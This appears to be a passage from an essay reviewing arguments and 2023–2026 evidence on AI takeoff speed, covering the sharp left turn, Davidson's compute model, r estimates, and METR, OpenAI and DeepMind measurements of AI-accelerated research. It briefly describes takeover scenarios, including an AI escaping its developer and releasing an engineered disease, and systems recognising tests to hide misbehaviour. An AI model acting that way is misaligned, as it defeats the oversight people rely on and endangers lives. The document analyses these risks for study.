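Other defenders of the older view meanwhile restated it in ways that relied less on self-improvement. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, described a "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expected that at some point an AI's abilities would start to work well in many areas at once, including areas its training never covered, but that the good behaviour it had learned would not carry over.

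Soares thought abilities would carry over more easily than goals because experience corrects factual mistakes. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will find that its experiments fail, and such corrections push every capable mind towards similar beliefs. Nothing similar corrects its goals, because an AI can pursue the wrong goal very successfully. His main analogy was human evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who use contraception.

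This argument depends on an AI's abilities spreading to new areas before people can fix its goals, which is much more likely if the change is abrupt. It doesn't require a takeoff within hours or an AI that rewrites its own code.

In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model* (2022), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind split the sharp left turn argument into three steps: abilities generalise widely, alignment methods that worked before fail, and people are unable to intervene. They treated the claim that abilities generalise suddenly as optional. But if the change is gradual, the third step is harder to defend, because people could notice their methods starting to fail while there was still time to stop.

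Quintin Pope disputed the analogy with human evolution in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Early humans learned a great deal during their lives, but most of that knowledge was lost when they died. Once culture let each generation keep what the last had learned, human abilities grew very quickly compared with the pace of evolution. AI developers already keep what a model learns in training and build on it, so AI has no similar gain to make from retaining knowledge. This objection is strong for models that do most of their learning in training, but weaker for a future AI that keeps learning on its own for months after its developers have finished work on it, because its abilities could grow beyond what they had tested.

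### A new kind of algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI safety, defended something very close to the original hard takeoff in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks that language models will not lead to superintelligence and that researchers who expect a gradual takeoff are mostly extrapolating from them. He expects superintelligence to come from a fairly simple, still undiscovered learning algorithm similar to the one the human brain uses.

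Byrnes's main evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain. People invented language, science and industry without an earlier civilisation to copy, whereas language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. He expects the new kind of AI to look unimportant until it is almost finished. He guesses that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research separate a version that seems irrelevant from superintelligence, and that training it will take surprisingly little computing power. Ten people would need three years to do 30 person-years of work, but 300 people would need only about five weeks if the work could be divided among them.

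Byrnes's forecast is much more specific than most arguments for a jump, because he says where the jump would come from and why the trend in language models would give no warning. It also depends on the uncertain claims that the algorithm exists, that language models will fall short of it, and that early versions of it will be nearly useless. Christiano would dispute the last claim. In 2021 he accepted that a new method can arrive dramatically, but he expected investors to be spending heavily on any method that might do this long before it happened.

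Strong language models could also either strengthen or weaken the case for hard takeoff. If they help with research, they might find the algorithm sooner and shorten those 30 person-years to days. But the new AI would appear in a world that already had millions of capable AI systems, and the companies that owned them would have the chips and staff to copy it.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

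In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written for a general audience, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train AI systems without understanding what goes on inside them, so the systems end up with goals that nobody chose. A superintelligence with such goals would use the world's resources for its own purposes, and people would not survive. This part of the argument is about what a superintelligence would want and be able to do, so it applies equally whether the superintelligence took a week or twenty years to arrive.

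Even in the book's illustrative story, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer, gains money and influence, and releases an engineered disease before it becomes vastly more intelligent. The seed AI described in 2001, by contrast, was supposed to become superintelligent first and act afterwards.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares still have to explain why people couldn't learn from their mistakes along the way. The older explanation was that takeoff would be too fast. They now emphasise that developers can test an AI only while it is too weak to take over, and that what they learn may not apply once it is strong enough.

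Clara Collier objected in a review for the magazine *Asterisk* that the book's conclusions had made more sense when they were combined with a fast takeoff. Her objection is a good one if weaker systems show their faults, because developers would then have years of relevant experience before the dangerous model arrived. It is much weaker if those systems can recognise tests and wait to misbehave. The book's argument therefore doesn't require a takeoff of hours or days, but it does require that people learn very little from the last safe AI about the first dangerous one.

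## Fast but continuous takeoff: models and measurements, 2023 to 2026

While Yudkowsky and his allies defended the idea of a sudden jump in AI capabilities, some researchers who expected continuous takeoff tried to estimate how long it would last. Most of their estimates were short. They assumed that takeoff would start gradually because AI would automate AI research one task at a time, but that later stages could be very fast because each improvement in AI would add to the research effort.

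### Davidson's compute-centric model

In January 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the research on AI risk, released *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. Only ability counts here, so an AI smart enough to do plumbing qualifies even before anyone has connected it to a robot body, as the blog Astral Codex Ten explains. This measure differs from Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, which used world output.

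The model ranks every AI on a scale called effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same ability with half the computing power, effective compute doubles on the same chips. Davidson had little evidence about how far apart the 20% and 100% points were on this scale. He put the gap between one and nine factors of ten, with the most weight around four, or a 10,000-fold increase.

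AI moves along the scale as companies spend more on training, chips improve and researchers find better algorithms. AI itself speeds up all three by attracting investors and doing a growing share of the research on chips and software.

In the median result, going from 20% to 100% took about three years. Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow within another one to twelve months. He also expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year for a while before AI was doing much of the research. At that pace, a 10,000-fold gap would close in four years even without AI speeding up the research. So takeoff in this model is short partly because the gap is fairly narrow and companies were already increasing effective compute quickly.

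Self-improvement matters more near the end. Davidson gave a rough calculation of how quickly human-level AI might double the efficiency of its own software:

1. About 20,000 good researchers work on AI software, and its efficiency doubles every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years.
2. By the time human-level AI arrives, the easy improvements have gone and a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years.
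3. A company that trains the AI with 10³² operations over four months has chips that perform about 10²⁵ operations a second. If it uses a tenth of them to run the AI, and each copy needs 10¹⁶ operations a second, it can run 100 million copies.
4. If each copy is as productive as a human researcher, 100 million of them do 4 million researcher-years of work in about two weeks. Davidson called it about a month.

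This assumes that 100 million researchers can divide up the work without getting in each other's way or waiting for experiments. The full model, which has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others, doesn't assume that. Davidson ran it many times, drawing each parameter's value from a range. Astral Codex Ten found that most changes to the main parameters moved the dates but still produced some kind of intelligence explosion. The explosion disappeared if extra researchers hardly helped or if bottlenecks were extreme. It also disappeared under the model's "conservative" settings, for reasons the blog couldn't identify.

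Some of the forecasts already look too slow. Davidson guessed that investors would recognize AI's potential around 2034, and the model's median date for AI that could do every job was about 2043. The model also doesn't test whether takeoff will be continuous. Davidson assumed that ability rises smoothly with effective compute, so the model leaves out the undiscovered kind of AI that MIRI worried about. It does show that someone who rejects a sudden jump in ability can still predict a very fast takeoff.

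### Why "slow takeoff" was a bad name

Davidson avoided the word "slow" and gave durations in years. Others kept using the word, and in 2024 a LessWrong contributor complained that people were calling a takeoff "slow" when it might reach superintelligence sooner than a "fast" one. The contributor preferred the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

Another contributor argued that smoothness mattered less than the time between the first AI useful enough to transform the world and the first AI far better than people at everything. Suppose the first takes 3 × 10³³ operations to train and the second takes 10³⁴. A company that roughly triples the size of its training runs every year would get from one to the other in about a year, without any jump. The takeoff would be just as short if it happened in 2050. "Short takeoff" would describe this well, but people found it too easy to confuse with "short timelines".

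The same contributor didn't expect the world economy to grow by 25% a year before AI was very superhuman, at least if AI came soon and improved mainly through software. Such a takeoff could easily count as fast by Christiano's four-year test.

### The mathematics of a software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of computer chips. Because it could be much faster than one that requires new chip factories, much of the recent debate about speed is about whether it is possible.

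Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured so that when *A* doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. Two numbers describe research on it:

- λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the rate of progress. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower.
- β measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once the software is twice as good.

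Once AI does all the research, the amount of research effort is proportional to *A*, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Therefore

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^λ / *A*^β = *k* × *A*^(λ − β)

where *k* is a constant. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, so everything depends on the ratio

r = λ / β

which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles.

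Suppose r is 1.2. After its software doubles, the company needs about 1.8 times as much research effort to keep improving at the same pace. The doubling gives it twice as much, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is 0.8, the company needs about 2.4 times as much effort but gets only twice as much, so the next doubling comes later.

The time each doubling takes, as a multiple of the one before, is 2^(β − λ). With β at 1 and a first doubling of six months:

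| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Months per doubling | Time to 32 times | Time to 1,024 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0, … | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 | The same | 6, 6, 6, 6, … | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 6, 6.9, 7.9, 9.1, … | 3.4 years | 10 years |

In the top row, the equation reaches infinity after 3.9 years, so software would have to reach some limit before then. Yudkowsky's 1996 sum of shrinking doublings came from the same kind of equation, with β set to zero because he assumed that research never got harder. Bostrom's recalcitrance meant much the same thing as β, but he mostly reasoned about it without estimating it.

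Progress is continuous in every row. Even the bottom row would be dramatic by ordinary standards, because software improves 32-fold in under four years on the same chips.

### Estimates of r

Researchers have tried to estimate r from the history of software. They need to know how much a program improved and how much research went into it, and the amount of research is usually much harder to find out. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish's developers run automatic test games for each proposed change, so they have an unusually good record of their effort. Epoch's estimate for computer vision was above 1, but the records of effort there are rougher and the uncertainty is large.

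Forethought, where Davidson now works, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in 2025, centred on about 1.2. If β is 1, each doubling takes about 1.5 times as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and about a sixth as long at the top. Forethought estimated a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

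A range that wide allows almost any answer to the question of whether progress would speed itself up. Chess may also be a poor guide to language models. A more efficient chess program does the same job with less computing power, but better training methods for language models can also make each AI a better researcher, which would raise r.

All of this evidence comes from periods when people did the research and both the number of researchers and the supply of chips were growing. The data therefore can't easily show what would happen if research labour grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same.

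### The shortage of chips for experiments

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Even a million brilliant researchers would spend most of their time waiting if they shared a single computer.

Economists describe such bottlenecks with a number called ρ, which measures how well one input can replace another. Davidson took a value of −0.5 from the economic cases that seemed most similar. The table applies this value to a simple case in which labour and experiments matter equally, the supply of chips is fixed, and only labour increases. For comparison, it also shows a ρ of zero, where extra labour always helps but by less and less.

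| Increase in research labour | Research output if ρ = 0 | Research output if ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 4 times |

With ρ at −0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers could only quadruple output. That would be a large one-off speed-up, but not an explosion.

One reply is that the supply of experiments can grow without more chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given size. Better researchers would also choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. And economists measured ρ in industries where neither the number of workers nor the number of machines ever grew a thousandfold, so nobody knows whether the same value would apply at that scale.

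These replies are strongest if small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones. Some algorithms may show their value only in very large training runs, in which case small experiments would miss them. Davidson takes this possibility seriously.

A security restriction at OpenAI provided some evidence that chips are already scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted research on its new Astra model, and within a week the computing power that researchers used for Astra-class models in the affected work fell by 59%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, reports that other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, which shows that chips were valuable but not how much research would slow down without more of them.

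### *AI 2027* and its successor

The best-known forecast of a fast, continuous takeoff is *AI 2027*, a story that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company month by month. In March 2027 the company has an AI that can do the work of its best programmers. By August its AI is also as good as its best researchers, and by the end of the year, about nine months after the first step, it has superintelligence. Each system helps to build the next, so readers can follow every step, but the government and the public have hardly any time to react.

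At the end of 2025, the same group released a model that people can run with their own assumptions. It tends to give a slower takeoff than the story, with a much wider spread. In some runs, AI gets from automated coding to superintelligence within months. In others, good ideas become scarce too quickly, and further progress takes years because companies must first build more chips. This is largely because r is above 1 in the fast runs and below 1 in the slow ones.

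The group's dates have moved as well. Late in 2025, *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* quoted Kokotajlo as saying that events were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that his date was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. A year later, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) judged that progress was several months ahead of the scenario. Both were comparing reality with the early part of the story, where AI helps human researchers. The nine-month takeoff comes later, so being ahead of schedule doesn't yet tell us much about how long takeoff would last.

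### What time horizons measure

Measurements had become much better by 2026. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the task length at which an AI is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR measures or estimates how long each of a large set of tasks takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from that time.

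The first version of the data showed time horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months, and that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that pace, the time horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier pace.

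The pace has clearly accelerated, but no single model has been far above the rest. A year at the new pace brings 3.3 doublings, which would have taken 23 months at the old pace. By AI Impacts' method, that is a discontinuity of 11 months, well short of the ten years it required before recording one.

METR has the least data on its longest tasks. In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, which suits the way developers train models. AI does worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also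 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

If choosing what to investigate is the hard part of research, a 27-hour time horizon on well-defined tasks overstates how close AI is to doing research on its own. In any case, time horizons measure the output of research. They rise when companies buy more chips or hire more people, as well as when AI helps, so they can't give a value for r.

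### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of a feedback loop comes from one company, Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, chips, staff and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

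That conclusion rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

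Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Progress can also double in speed without a feedback loop. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. People invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The judgement that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration is therefore as important as the measurement of that acceleration, and less certain.

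Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Including the models that Anthropic had built but not released makes this much harder to argue. Progress then looks more like steady acceleration, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to 1.9.

#### How much faster are the researchers?

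If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure in roughly this way:

1. Overall progress combines growth in training compute with growth in software. Training compute isn't growing any faster than before, so software has to make up the difference. If each used to contribute half, doubling the total means that software improves three times as fast. If software contributed two-thirds, it improves 2.5 times as fast.
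2. Better software requires both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't change, a threefold speed-up in software takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the figure at four to nine.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour required today is higher still, perhaps ten times what people could do alone.

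Cotra compares this to a bubble in which Anthropic's researchers live through ten days for every day outside. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff said their internal models made them about twelve times as productive. The two figures are surprisingly close, but this is less impressive than it looks because the tenfold figure depends heavily on the assumptions in the first two steps.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. This is a reason to change the assumption that software supplies half of progress. If it supplied 90%, software would need to improve only 2.1 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, which would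 take about 4.5 times as much labour instead of nine times.

Kaplan's remark makes a software intelligence explosion easier to imagine, because progress evidently doesn't require ever larger training runs. But Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it for experiments as well as for the final training run.

#### From a speed-up to an explosion

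Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's result points to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026) was more cautious in *Updates from METR report*. He found strong evidence that AI will soon automate all AI research, and moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after it does.

He divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks what METR's findings say about each:

- Better AI supplies more research labour. This stage is much stronger than he had thought, since a moderate improvement in AI produced a large increase in labour.
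- More labour produces more research, even if the number of chips doesn't grow any faster. This is also stronger than he had thought. Some economists believed that chips would hold research back almost at once, and a doubling in speed rules that out.
- More research produces better AI. He raised his estimate of this only a little.

A bottleneck could still appear later. In the earlier table, with ρ at −0.5, about six times as much labour doubles research output, but no amount of labour can more than quadruple it. A company could therefore see its output double, with no sign of a bottleneck, when that output is already half the maximum that adding labour can achieve.

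Davidson thought the evidence "could go either way" on whether progress would keep accelerating. *AI 2027* sounded more convinced that it would. Davidson added that even without an intelligence explosion, automating AI research would probably make progress two to three times as fast, and that people couldn't handle that pace.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI measures how much of its research can be done by AI. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated how often its agents finished researchers' tasks without further help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports.

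Success rates varied widely around the averages. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If a researcher splits the week evenly between the two, and checking the agents' work takes no time, the researcher still has to do 48% of the work. That makes the researcher about twice as productive, even though agents do most of the monitoring.

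OpenAI had made a similar point in September. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But it expected overall progress to be slower than such figures suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate would take up a growing share of researchers' time. People still set the priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

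Success rates are a better measure than lines of code of how much agents contribute to better models, but they depend on which tasks researchers delegate. The rates understate progress if researchers assign harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn which jobs agents do well and delegate only those. An agent can also complete a task that contributes nothing to a better model.

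Google DeepMind reported almost the opposite of METR's result. It found that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Decrypt, October 2026). Its internal index of capabilities rose at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

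A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile if both are about speed, but research also gets harder over time, so a company that needs twice as much effort every year to keep the same pace might get a great deal of help from AI and still see a straight line on its index. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, so the October report deserves more weight for now.

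### Why nobody has measured r

To measure r, someone would have to hold the stock of chips fixed, record how much research went into the software, and see how much better the software became. No company has done this. Anthropic's index and METR's time horizons measure how good the models are, OpenAI's success rates measure part of what goes into the research, and the stock of chips has kept growing. METR (2026) warned in July that a trend in capabilities can't show how much of the progress came from AI without an estimate of what everything else contributed. Individual successes, such as an AI improving a well-known algorithm, are difficult to compare with human effort, and people mostly report the attempts that worked.

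Even with perfect measurements of speed, it would take a while to tell the possibilities apart. Suppose software used to double every 12 months, and automated research suddenly cuts this to six. The next two doublings would take 11.2 months if r is 1.2 and 12.9 months if r is 0.8. After a fourfold improvement, the two paths are less than two months apart, a gap that ordinary variation between models could easily hide.

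If r is 0.8, the doubling time also takes more than three years to climb back to 12 months. Progress would look impressively fast throughout, even though the feedback loop was too weak to sustain it. So we should expect a doubling in speed like the one at Anthropic both at the beginning of a software intelligence explosion and after a large, temporary boost. We could tell the two apart by checking whether doubling times keep shrinking once AI is doing nearly all the research and the supply of chips is growing no faster than before.

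Anthropic's safety policy already sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the rate of progress from its highest sustained level before AI contributed much. Cotra describes a company filing that said Anthropic "may imminently meet" this threshold, and thinks Anthropic already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

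### Several firms or one?

The AI research that might speed itself up is happening at very few companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use AI for a large part of their own work. This is less concentrated than the single project Yudkowsky imagined in 2001, but far more concentrated than the economy-wide growth Hanson expected.

METR's figures are weak evidence that one of the three, Anthropic, is improving faster than the rest. METR estimates a speed-up of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models and 1.4 times for all developers' models together. A firm improving at 1.9 times the old rate would gain six months of old-rate progress each year on a firm improving at 1.4 times. But METR suggested that the gap might instead arise because Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other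 companies' are.

Secrecy could make a lead last longer. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that Anthropic has knowledge its rivals lack and could use, and that its advantage could leak. In 2008 Hanson expected such leaks to keep leads small, and for most of the time since, they have.

The gap between released and internal models matters more as progress speeds up. If a company always keeps its best model to itself for three months and time horizons double every seven months, the internal model's time horizon is about a third longer than the best public model's. At 3.6 months per doubling it is nearly 80% longer, and at one month per doubling it is eight times as long. Faster progress therefore leaves outsiders knowing much less about what the company has, even if it is no more secretive than before.

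Rivals may also have internal models, so this gap separates AI companies from everyone else more than from each other. If experiments are the bottleneck, the firms with the most chips will also be hard to overtake, and a small team with a brilliant idea will struggle to test it. If experiments aren't the bottleneck and r is well above 1, a lead of a few months could let one firm leave the others behind even if progress stays continuous.
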